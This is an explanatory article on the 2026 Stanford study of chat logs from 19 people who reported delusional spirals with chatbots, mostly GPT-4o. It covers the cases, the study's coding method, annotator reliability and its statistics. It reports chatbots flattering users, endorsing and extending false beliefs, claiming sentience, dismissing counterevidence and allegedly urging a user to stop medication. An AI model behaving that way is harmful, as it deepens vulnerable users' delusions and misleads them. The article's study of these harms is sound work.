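# Delusional spirals in the 2026 Stanford chatbot-log study: how users and chatbots reinforced false beliefs

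## What is a delusional spiral?

A delusional spiral is a stretch of conversation with an AI chatbot in which a person's false beliefs grow or harden while the chatbot affirms and extends them. The phrase became popular in August 2025 through a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto-area corporate recruiter. For three weeks that May, Brooks believed he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. A syndicated version of the article, DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, reports that he talked with OpenAI's ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days.

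Brooks later described the episode in an NPR interview that appears in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). It began with a question about pi and moved on to the nature of mathematics, and ChatGPT soon told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he had not graduated from high school, the chatbot replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and had made ChatGPT sentient, and he contacted government authorities in two countries to warn them. Nobody responded, and he began to doubt his claims. He stopped believing them after he took them to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible.

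Stories like this one had been circulating for about a year when a Stanford-led team published the first in-depth study of the conversations themselves. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that produces a chatbot's text.)

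### Delusion, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." A false belief is therefore not a delusion if the person can give it up when shown better evidence.

Psychiatrists sort delusions by theme. People with grandiose delusions believe that they have exceptional abilities, wealth or fame. Brooks's belief about his formula is an example. People with persecutory delusions believe that someone is going to harm or harass them. People with erotomanic delusions falsely believe that someone else is in love with them. The manual's definition was written with human admirers in mind, but in chatbot cases the supposed lover can be the chatbot.

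The line between a delusion and a strongly held idea is blurry and depends partly on how firmly the person holds the belief against clear evidence. Brooks is a borderline case because he acted on his belief for weeks but gave it up after a second chatbot contradicted it. A single chat message gives even less indication of whether a belief would survive contrary evidence. The Stanford team therefore used a looser standard than the DSM's and counted a message as delusional if it seemed to sincerely endorse something impossible or extremely implausible.

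Psychosis is a broader term than delusion. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes it as a collection of symptoms involving some loss of contact with reality. These symptoms include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that other people do not) and incoherent speech. A person can have a delusion without the other symptoms.

"AI psychosis" is a press label that spread in mid-2025 for delusions or psychosis linked to chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and several psychiatrists objected to it because the reported cases centered on delusions, with little sign of hallucinations or disordered thought. Some clinicians still use it, with caveats. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses it only as a descriptive label and makes no causal claims. *Artificial intelligence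 (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) applies it to cases where intensive chatbot use is associated with delusional thinking.

Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions" because it is broader and names a symptom, whereas "psychosis" suggests a diagnosis. The term also fits their evidence, which included chat logs and some self-reported information but no official diagnoses.

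Delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work on the "influencing machine," a delusion in which patients with schizophrenia believed a device was acting on them, in some versions through invisible wires connected to the bed. Unlike that imagined machine, a chatbot is real and answers the user, so how it produces its answers matters here.

### How a chatbot writes a reply

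Developers train a large language model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model generates a continuation one small piece of text at a time. The conversation so far includes the user's messages and, just as importantly, the chatbot's own earlier replies. (There is a limit on length, so in a very long conversation the oldest material may drop out or survive only as a summary.)

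This procedure doesn't distinguish statements that have been checked from those that haven't. If an early reply calls a user's formula a breakthrough, that reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts every later one, and more talk of a breakthrough fits that text better than a sudden reversal. The model's training can counteract this, and chatbots do sometimes object, but the effect of training may weaken as the conversation grows. Amanda Askell, who works on the behavior of the chatbot Claude at its developer, Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognizing that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course. Her remark appears in Longreads' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (2025), a digest of the article on Brooks.

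A new conversation normally starts without this accumulated text. However, some products have a memory feature that stores facts about the user or material from past chats and inserts them into later conversations, so a false belief can carry over from one chat to the next. Users can also transfer text themselves. One participant in the Stanford study asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into multiple conversations.

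This may explain why Gemini was able to help end Brooks's delusion, since it had not spent three weeks helping to build the theory. But Gemini is also a different model from a different company, and we can't tell from his story alone which difference mattered.

The other property of chatbots discussed repeatedly in this literature is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, praise or elevate the user regardless of merit. One likely source is how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If the people comparing replies like agreement and praise, the chatbot learns to provide them along with useful answers. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that both human raters and the models trained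 on their choices sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a truthful one.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and within days users reported that it was praising dangerous decisions and endorsing delusional thinking. The company withdrew the update and attributed the problem in part to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update can't explain all the reported cases of delusion, because OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began reverting it three days later. Brooks's three weeks fell in May, and at least one other well-documented case had already ended in a hospital in March.

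### From a psychiatrist's warning to a support group

In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, summarizes his argument that a chatbot seems alive while the user knows it is a machine, and that this dissonance could feed delusions in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases at the time and illustrated the risk with invented ones, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, or one who has devised a planet-saving climate plan with its help.

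By August 2025, when he published a second editorial, users, relatives and journalists had written to Østergaard about very long chatbot sessions in which unusual ideas had become firm beliefs. These letters are weak evidence, since a psychiatrist known for predicting chatbot delusions is likely to hear from people who think they have seen one. He told Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it. He asked for case reports from clinicians, interviews with patients and controlled experiments.

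Newspapers and magazines reported cases sooner than the journals did. In May 2025, Rolling Stone described people whose partners had come to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor or a living being. In June, the New York Times told the story of Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who, as Dolan recounts, asked ChatGPT about simulation theory and ended up talking to it for as much as 16 hours a day. The chatbot allegedly encouraged him to stop taking his medication and told him he could fly if he believed it totally. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported on a 56-year-old man who developed paranoid beliefs during prolonged conversations with ChatGPT, and the case ended in death. That man had a history of mental illness, but Brooks did not, so not all the press cases fit Østergaard's original picture of a user already known to be vulnerable.

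The case that ended in a hospital in March 2025 led to the founding of the Human Line Project, the main support organization in this area. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) reports that a relative of Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec, emailed his family to say he had developed a sentient AI named AlisS that was capable of love. When police reached his home, he seemed not to have eaten or slept in days. He told the chatbot that the hospital was keeping him for 21 days, and it replied that it would never leave him. According to Brisson, the man had no history of mental health problems.

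Brisson found little help available, so he looked for similar cases. He sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. Ten answered in the first week, and six of them described a hospitalization or a death. Patriquin dates the project's launch to the end of March 2025, although Futurism's *Reality Check* places it in the summer. Brooks, one of the people Brisson contacted, became the project's first employee that September.

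The project's support group began as a Reddit chat and moved to Discord when the chat became unwieldy. It has around 200 members, according to Michigan Public. Some are recovering from their own spirals, and others are relatives or friends of people who have been through one. One moderator, James, joined after reading a New York Times article about Brooks and recognizing his own story a few paragraphs in. When he started reading, he was still convinced that ChatGPT was alive, and he had spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI.

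The project also connects people with lawyers, reporters and academics, and it had documented more than 240 cases by November 2025. Because its volunteers search online forums for stories of harm, that count does not measure how common such harm is among chatbot users. The best-known estimate of a rate comes from OpenAI, which estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. The estimate does not separate people whom the chatbot made worse from people who were already ill and also used it.

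Lawyers and officials acted before better data were available. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that alleged harms including addiction, delusions and suicide. One of the plaintiffs was Brooks, whom the Human Line Project had referred to the lawyers. The next month, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs."

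### What was missing

By the end of 2025, there were lawsuits, a support group and many press stories, but very little research on what users and chatbots had actually written to each other. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times had gone furthest by analyzing Brooks's transcript in detail, but it was only one man's conversation. Moore and colleagues identify two academic papers that came close, but say that neither analyzed the patients' transcripts. One was a case study of a single person. For the other, researchers reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such notes can record that a patient became deluded while using a chatbot, but they generally don't show which message came first or what the chatbot wrote back.

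The March 2026 study aimed to fill this gap by applying a single set of labels to full logs from many users. The Human Line Project referred 12 of the 19 cases, according to Patriquin (2026) in *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*.

Even a complete log leaves open whether the user or the chatbot drives the delusion forward. Brooks remembers the chatbot making the grand claims while he had doubts, at least at first. Another user might start with a fully formed belief that the chatbot only repeats. Or each might mostly repeat itself, the user because the belief is already fixed and the chatbot because its own earlier replies are part of the text it is continuing. Changing chatbots could prevent many spirals if chatbots introduce the beliefs, but it would only remove some of the encouragement if users bring the beliefs with them. The correlations that Moore and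 colleagues found in the logs cannot settle the question, and they took it up in a companion paper.

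## What did the study collect, and what does "nearly half of messages" mean?

Moore and colleagues gathered some of their logs through an online survey, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and asked for volunteers to help study how chatbots interact with users and whether they might unintentionally cause harm. Respondents could give a few demographic details, describe their experience and upload their chat logs, and every question was optional. The researchers advertised the survey on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details, with the owners' consent, before the researchers read the logs. Journalists also referred some people after investigating the events in those people's logs.

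This produced 19 usable logs. The team left out eight logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to parse (such as images), and logs that did not appear to show evidence of delusions. Because of that last exclusion, every log shows signs of delusion, so the study can describe what such conversations contain but not how often chatbot users have them. The study also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily and came to no harm.

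We know little about the 19 people. The Human Line Project's logs came without demographics. According to the paper's text, three men and one woman, aged between 30 and 55, supplied some, but the paper's table of participants lists five, four men and one woman.

We know more about what they came to believe, because the researchers read all the transcripts. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories and nine involved discussions of AI sentience, with some overlap. Six included rituals, such as a special greeting meant to confirm the chatbot's identity. Four people felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt someone was watching them. One user started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot drew comparisons with Einstein. One participant died by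 suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

Widespread fabrication of the logs seems unlikely. Reporters had corroborated the real-life events in some of them, and the team's separate interviews with many of the same users matched the logs. Incompleteness is a bigger concern, and how much is missing varies a lot from person to person.

### A few people account for most of the messages

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages, but the mean is about 82 and the longest has 5,067. Most of the messages therefore come from longer conversations, since the half with 14 messages or fewer can hold at most 9% of the total.

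The messages are distributed just as unevenly across participants. One participant's log contains 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and a second contains 67,759. Those two people account for almost half of the messages, and the top six account for 77%. Five participants contributed only one conversation each. The smallest of those conversations has 125 messages, and the five together make up less than 1% of the total.

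A given rate of delusional messages also doesn't mean quite the same thing in a large log as in a small one. The eleven logs with timestamps each span between 346 and 1,006 days. A log that covers two or three years probably includes plenty of ordinary requests from before the trouble started or alongside it, while a log with one conversation may contain only the conversation that its owner thought was harmful.

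Nearly all the conversations whose model is known were with OpenAI's products. Among messages labeled with a model, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o and 11.8% from chats with GPT-5. Eight of the logs, all PDF or Word files, have no model label, but they contain only about 6% of the messages. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses the same logs to test newer chatbots, reports 89.5% GPT-4o and 10.5% GPT-5 among 174,636 chatbot messages. Those shares add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out messages from other or unidentified models. By either count, most of the data comes from GPT-4o. The Stanford team did not have enough data to draw conclusions about differences between the two models, although the GPT-5 messages also showed sycophancy and delusions.

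ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch each time a user edits an earlier message or asks for a different reply. Before coding began, the researchers kept one branch per conversation, either the one marked as current or, failing that, the deepest one. Many of the replies that users rejected and regenerated are therefore missing. The researchers also dropped hidden messages, which never appear on the user's screen but can still influence what the chatbot writes. As a result, the analysis covers roughly what the user saw, but not everything the model received.

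### How the researchers wrote the codes

There was no ready-made list of things to look for in such conversations, so the team built one. Five members read samples of every log, plus the three complete logs they had at the time, and noted recurring themes. They combined these with ideas from psychiatry, including two standard questionnaires for rating psychotic symptoms. A board-certified psychiatrist in the group guided the refinement of the list.

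The first list had 53 codes. The researchers tested them on sampled messages, had a language model label the same messages, and studied the disagreements. After three rounds they had 28 codes, chosen to balance how worrying a behavior was with how often it appeared. Eighteen codes apply to chatbot messages and ten to user messages.

Each code has a written description with examples that fit and examples that don't. The central code, for endorsing a delusion, covers only beliefs that look genuine, so jokes, hypotheticals and fiction don't count. It also excludes commonly held beliefs "even if they may be false," such as astrology and the common religions. Sexual roleplay doesn't count unless the message explicitly endorses a delusion, for example that the chatbot is sentient.

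### How the annotator scored a message

The team could not label 391,562 messages by hand, so they used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, as the annotator. For each code, the annotator received the code's description and examples, the message to label, and the three messages before it. It then had to write a short rationale, quote the exact words that supported its decision, and give a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakably present).

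Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." The annotator would score that message separately against each of the 18 chatbot codes. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. The researchers raised the threshold to 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence, and for a few others, to reduce false positives. The procedure required more than five million judgments across the whole dataset.

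A single message can match several codes. The codebook lists the sentence about conscious emergence as an example of both endorsing a delusion and ascribing grand significance to the user or the chat. Those codes belong to different categories (delusional content and sycophancy), so the sentence counts toward both totals.

With only three messages of context, the annotator can't see that a user and a chatbot agreed to write a story 50 messages ago, and it may take a line of fiction for a sincere claim. Moore and colleagues went through many rounds of revision to help the annotator tell roleplay from sincere statements, but some cases don't fit neatly into either category. One participant began by using the chatbot to generate fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character.

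### How often the annotator was wrong

To check the labels, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. Ten were messages the annotator had marked as matches, and ten were random. Three team members judged each message without seeing the annotator's label, and the majority judgment served as the standard.

The annotator agreed with the human majority on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. Raw agreement can be misleading, since two raters who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance:

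kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In this check, the annotator gave 299 yes labels and the human majority gave 191. Random labels at those rates would agree about 49% of the time. The observed agreement was 77.9%, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57. The published figure is 0.566.

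The human raters did not always agree with each other either. All three gave the same answer on only 74% of the messages, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was .613. The annotator thus appears almost as reliable as a human rater. This comparison probably overstates its reliability a little, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion and so is easier to agree with.

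A more serious problem is that half of the 560 messages were in the sample because the annotator had already flagged them. The random half better shows how the annotator performs on ordinary messages. It flagged 49 of those 280 messages, about twice as many as the 25 that the human majority flagged. Both flagged 19 of the same messages, so the annotator raised 30 false alarms and missed 6 real cases.

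We can't just halve the published rates, though. The random half contains ten messages for each code, so very rare codes count as much as very common ones, and the error rates differ greatly between codes. When the annotator flagged a chatbot message for claiming sentience, the human majority agreed in 13 of 14 cases. For friendly, non-romantic affection from the chatbot, they agreed in 1 of 6, and one of the wrongly flagged messages consisted mostly of the words "Roger that, Commander Data." For ascribing grand significance, they agreed in 4 of 13, but the human raters barely agreed with each other about that code.

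The two codes for endorsing a delusion fall in the middle. Humans confirmed 8 of the 12 user messages that the annotator flagged and 9 of the 12 chatbot messages. The annotator also missed two real cases for each code, which together make up half of the eight cases it missed in the entire check. With 20 messages per code, we can't tell whether the published rates of explicit delusion are too high or too low.

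For two codes, suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts, two researchers read every user message the annotator had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, and used only the confirmed messages in the analysis. They did not do this for chatbot messages flagged for encouraging self-harm or violence. In the check sample, humans confirmed only 3 of the 10 flagged messages in each of those categories.

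Moore and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to pick out messages for people to read.

### What counts as a sign of delusion

The study reports that more than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, "show signs of delusions." A message counts toward this figure if it matches any one of the eight codes in a category. Only two of those codes require the message to endorse a delusion, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the messages were delusional.

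The table below lists all eight. The rates are averages across participants, and the last column gives the result of the human check.

| Code in the "delusional" category | Share of that speaker's messages | Flagged messages that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot: misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot: endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
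| Chatbot: claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User: claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User: metaphysical themes | 19.3% | 8 of 13 |
| User: treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| User: endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The most common code, metaphysical themes, covers talk of topics such as awakening, consciousness, resonance and souls, and its description includes astrology. A message about astrology therefore counts as a "sign of delusion" in the 45%, even though the code for endorsing a delusion doesn't treat astrology as one.

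The sentience codes are broad as well. The user message "Do you feel angry?" matches because it implies that the chatbot might have feelings. The chatbot message "I love you" also matches, even if both sides are playing a romantic scene.

The code for misrepresented abilities is the weakest part of the category. It includes a chatbot's claim to have done something physical, which would often be part of a delusional exchange. But it also includes overstated certainty and promises a chatbot can't keep, such as keeping a secret. These faults needn't have anything to do with delusion. The annotator applied this code to more than a third of chatbot messages, and humans rejected 9 of the 14 flagged messages they checked. Some of the 45% must be messages that received only this code, possibly by mistake, but the published figures don't show how many.

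A broad category is useful because belief in a conscious chatbot was central to many of these spirals. From reading the transcripts, the researchers judged that this belief often came before other delusions, such as imagined scientific discoveries made with the chatbot's help. Including sentience and mysticism alongside outright false claims also gives a fuller picture of what the conversations were about. The category rate shows reasonably well how common these themes were in the logs, but it is a poor measure of how many messages were delusional. The researchers warn that several of their codes describe things that also happen in conversations without any delusion.

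The two "endorses a delusion" rows measure explicit delusions better than the headline figure does. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper on who influenced whom, gives the raw counts for those rows. Users endorsed a delusion in 27,677 messages (15.3% of theirs), and chatbots did so in 59,822 (28.6% of theirs). Together, these are about 22% of all messages, roughly half the headline figure.

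Even the 22% figure needs careful reading because, as Mehta and colleagues point out, the labels describe the content of a message, not what anyone believed or how firmly. A person convinced of a cosmic mission may still spend most of the day asking the chatbot to fix a paragraph or continue a list, and none of those messages would be counted. A user may also write one wild sentence late at night and not believe it the next morning. So a rate of 15% does not mean that users were deluded 15% of the time.

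The higher chatbot rate alone can't show that chatbots led and users followed. A chatbot's reply is often several paragraphs long, while a user's message may be a few words, so the reply has more chances to contain something that matches. Working out who influenced whom requires the order of the messages, which Mehta and colleagues analyze with a statistical model.

### Averages across people and shares of messages

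Moore and colleagues calculated the 45% by averaging the rates of the 19 participants, so it is not literally a share of all the messages. The person with 125 messages counts as much in this average as the person with 121,415. This is a sensible choice, because otherwise two people would supply almost half of every result.

Explicit delusions appear in 15.5% of user messages when averaged across participants and 15.3% when all messages are pooled. The gap is much larger for romantic interest. Chatbot messages expressing it average 9.1% across participants, but the annotator found 45,086 of them, more than 21% of all chatbot messages. For user messages, the figures are 5.8% and about 14%. Romantic messages were concentrated among a few participants with the longest logs, so a typical participant saw much less romance than the totals suggest.

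The paper contains a second "nearly half" that is easy to misread. In a caption, Moore and colleagues write that participants assign personhood to the chatbot "47.9% of the time," and their executive summary repeats it. Yet the table of codes puts the rate at 18.7% of user messages. The two numbers fit together once we know that the chart shows the chance of seeing a code at least once in the next three messages. If a code appears in a fraction p of messages, and each message is independent of the others, that chance is

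1 − (1 − p)³

About 19.6% of all user messages, pooled rather than averaged across people, treat the chatbot as a person. Putting 0.196 into the formula gives 0.48, so the 47.9% describes runs of three messages rather than single messages.

The authors write in one passage that all 19 logs contained romantic messages from the user, and in another that 15 of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest. The second figure matches the number of participants with at least five such messages, the threshold the authors use in their table of codes. The other four may have sent only a few, and some of those could be the annotator's mistakes.

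*AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, a news item from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), wrongly describes the material as transcripts of "19 real conversations." The study had 19 people and 4,761 conversations. A reader of the news item could easily imagine 19 chats that each went wrong from start to finish, but most of the conversations were short and many may have been unremarkable. The item also states as fact that AI "amplifies the user's distorted beliefs," whereas the paper describes its findings as correlations.

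### Is sycophancy in 70% or 80% of chatbot messages?

The preprint gives inconsistent figures for sycophancy, the other widely quotable result. In the introduction, Moore and colleagues write that markers of sycophancy appear in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but the caption of the chart they cite gives more than 70%. The executive summary that accompanies the citation for the published version, in the proceedings of the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), also gives more than 70%, so "more than 70%" is the safer figure to quote.

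The preprint doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is a change in which codes count as sycophancy. The text lists six, including the chatbot's claim to understand the user as nobody else does. In the results table, that code is under relationships instead, which leaves five sycophancy codes, the same number as in *DelusionEval*. But the code appears in only 7.7% of chatbot messages on average, so moving it could account for a few percentage points at most.

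Whichever figure is right, positive affirmation accounts for most of it. The annotator found this code in 65% of chatbot messages. (The paper calls reflective summary, at 36.3%, the most common sycophancy code, but its own table puts it third, behind positive affirmation and grand significance, at 37.5%.) Positive affirmation includes remarks like "Great idea" and "You're on the right track," as well as reassurance without praise. Many chatbots also write this way when helping with ordinary tasks, such as a cover letter. Without logs from ordinary users, we can't say whether 70% is unusually high or was normal for GPT-4o.

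The rarer codes may be more telling because they describe behavior that isn't a normal part of helping someone with a task. In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user or eventually would, and in 2.7% it explained away evidence against the story it had built with the user. But these codes were also the least validated. In the sample used to check the codes, humans confirmed neither of the two messages flagged for claims of admiration, and no messages were flagged for dismissed evidence.

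The true rate for the grand-significance code could be far below 37.5%, because only 4 of 13 flagged messages were confirmed. If the rate were reliable, this would be the most important code, since telling users their ideas will change history is much closer to a grandiose delusion than telling them "Great idea." The logs do contain extreme examples, such as a chatbot telling a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP."

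Users expressed a friendly, non-romantic bond with the chatbot in 21.6% of their messages, and chatbots expressed one in 10.8% of theirs. Explicit statements of distress outside the crisis messages were much rarer. Users mentioned feeling isolated in 1.6% of their messages and a mental health diagnosis in 1.4%, though 16 of the 19 users mentioned isolation at least five times and 15 mentioned a diagnosis that often. Each code about self-harm or violence applied to less than 0.5% of messages. One bad reply to such a message can do great damage, however, and these percentages don't measure how chatbots responded.

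### Funding and access to the data

OpenAI, whose chatbots account for most of the logs, helped fund the study with a gift. OpenAI and Google also provided credits for using their models. The researchers received a grant from the US National Science Foundation, and Jared Moore, the lead author, held a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The results are unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no obvious sign that its funding led the researchers to soften them.

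The researchers published their codebook, their annotation tool and the annotator's labels, but not the full logs, which could expose participants who had been in distress. Outsiders can therefore count the labels again but can't check most of them against the messages. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues later released 589 de-identified excerpts from 18 of the participants, averaging about 19 messages each. The team picked these excerpts because they showed the behaviors being studied, so nobody can use them to recalculate how common those behaviors were.

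## How did the chatbots respond to users' beliefs, affection and crises?

As they read the logs in the Stanford study, Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased what a user had said and extrapolated from it, then told the user that they were unique and that their thoughts or actions had grand implications.

In one exchange, a user recalled an earlier conversation about whether an AI's inability to feel stillness "could be a bar to sentience." The chatbot suggested exploring the idea and called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy." It gave this praise even though the user's remark was tentative and, if anything, a reason to doubt that AI is sentient.

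After a user described a magnetic energy system, a chatbot replied that they had "essentially outlined a system" that stores energy in a stable plasma arc. The reply takes for granted that the device could work, though it reads like a neutral summary. In another message, a chatbot called the user "the human mind that brought me closest to a form of emergent intelligence." One user was told that they would soon be interviewed, validated and "probably heavily recruited." Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes Moore's shorthand for such flattery, "you're Einstein" and "that's a million dollar idea."

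The false beliefs sometimes started with the user and sometimes with the chatbot. One participant talked about cosmology after discussing sexual trauma and prophecies, and the chatbot encouraged them mainly by echoing their statements. When another asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy, mind and reality, the chatbot responded with a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory," which the two then developed together. A third participant concluded from the chatbot's incorrect explanation of some physics that they had invented a way to see into the future. When this person decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them for it.

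We don't know how common the full pattern was, because the researchers noticed it while reading and did not count it. Their codes cover some of its parts separately, but none covers extending a user's idea, and the code for reflective summaries excludes replies that add substantial new content. Extending may be the most important step, since a remark has to be developed before it becomes a theory, but the only evidence for it is in the quoted exchanges and case summaries.

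Restating what someone has said is also a normal part of good listening. Moore and colleagues are concerned that the chatbots restated users' ideas without then questioning them. They cite cognitive models of psychosis in which an overvalued idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it uncritically instead of testing it against reality.

### Explaining away doubts

During discussions of AI sentience and "emergence," one participant showed the chatbot articles and passed on accounts from people they knew, but the chatbot dismissed this outside evidence. The user came to believe that the chatbot was being "tormented," and the chatbot persuaded the user that they were in "danger" for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress."

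A story that powerful people are hiding the truth can make later doubts easy to dismiss, because a believer would expect skeptical articles, and skeptical friends would seem to have been fooled. The published summary of this case doesn't quote the chatbot's replies to the articles, so it is unclear whether the chatbot argued this way or dismissed them without an argument.

The codebook contains a clearer example of the reasoning. A user tested an idea, apparently a method for factoring numbers, and the first run failed to produce a factor. The chatbot replied that this did not make the idea wrong and that they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification." One failed run rarely refutes an idea, but the chatbot did not say what result would, and it presented the failure as a stage in a program that was going to plan.

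In 16 of the 19 logs, the annotator found at least five messages that dismissed evidence. That count is no more reliable than the 2.7% rate for this code, which the human check could not confirm. The human raters agreed with each other about the code no more than expected by chance.

Even an accurate rate would not show how often the chatbot gave way when a user raised a good objection. Most messages contain no counterevidence to dismiss, so dismissals are bound to make up a low share of all messages. It would be more useful to look at the moments when users expressed doubt, but the study has no code for those.

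The chatbots did not always stick to their claims. One user complained that the chatbot sometimes said it had access to everything and sometimes said it didn't, adding, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." A correct answer may not help much if the chatbot has contradicted it before and may do so again.

Some users also explained away the evidence themselves. Moore and colleagues end their paper with a message from a participant who seems to have concluded that the chatbot had told them something false. The participant suggested the chatbot might not have known it was lying, and wrote that a true friend "wouldn't just turn their back after one fight."

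### Replies to affection

The researchers saw two groups among users who believed their chatbot was sentient. Some treated the chatbot as a friend and collaborator and imagined discovering fantastical technologies with it. Others formed romantic relationships with it and engaged in erotic roleplay. All 19 participants expressed friendship toward the chatbot, and 15 expressed romantic interest, according to Moore and colleagues' executive summary for the published version. The preprint gives both this figure for romantic interest and a higher one.

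To study how the chatbots responded, the researchers took each user message that expressed romantic interest and checked whether the chatbot expressed romantic interest in at least one of the next three messages. They compared how often this happened with a baseline, the chance of finding a romantic chatbot message in any three messages. They estimated the baseline with the same formula as before, 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the overall rate of romantic chatbot messages.

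Moore and colleagues report that after a user sent a romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, sentience claims were 2.3 times as likely. However, the chart's caption labels these figures as odds ratios, which are different from ratios of probabilities.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 90% chance means odds of 9. Going from 50% to 90% therefore multiplies the odds by 9 but the probability by only 1.8.

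This matters here because the baselines are high. The annotator found romantic interest in about 21.5% of all chatbot messages, which gives a baseline of 52% for three messages. A 52% chance can't become 7.4 times as likely, since that would be far more than 100%. As an odds ratio, the figure makes sense:

baseline odds = 0.517 / 0.483 ≈ 1.07

odds after a romantic user message = 7.4 × 1.07 ≈ 7.9

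probability = 7.9 / (1 + 7.9) ≈ 89%

The table below converts the other published ratios in the same way, using the totals for each speaker from Mehta and colleagues. The percentages are approximate because the ratios are rounded.

| User's message | What appeared in the next three messages | Odds ratio | Baseline chance | Chance after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses romantic interest | Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 7.4 | 52% | 89% |
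| Expresses romantic interest | Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 3.9 | 56% | 83% |
| Expresses romantic interest | User endorses a delusion | 0.4 | 39% | 21% |
| Treats the chatbot as a person | Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 2.3 | 56% | 75% |
| Treats the chatbot as a person | Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 1.5 | 52% | 62% |
| Treats the chatbot as a person | Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 1.3 | 78% | 82% |

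In terms of probability, romantic replies were about 1.7 times as likely after a romantic message as at baseline. Sentience claims were about 1.5 times as likely after a romantic message and 1.3 times as likely after the user treated the chatbot as a person. Most readers would take the published ratios to mean much larger increases. Still, the chance of a romantic reply after a romantic message was 89%, so the chatbots rarely turned users down.

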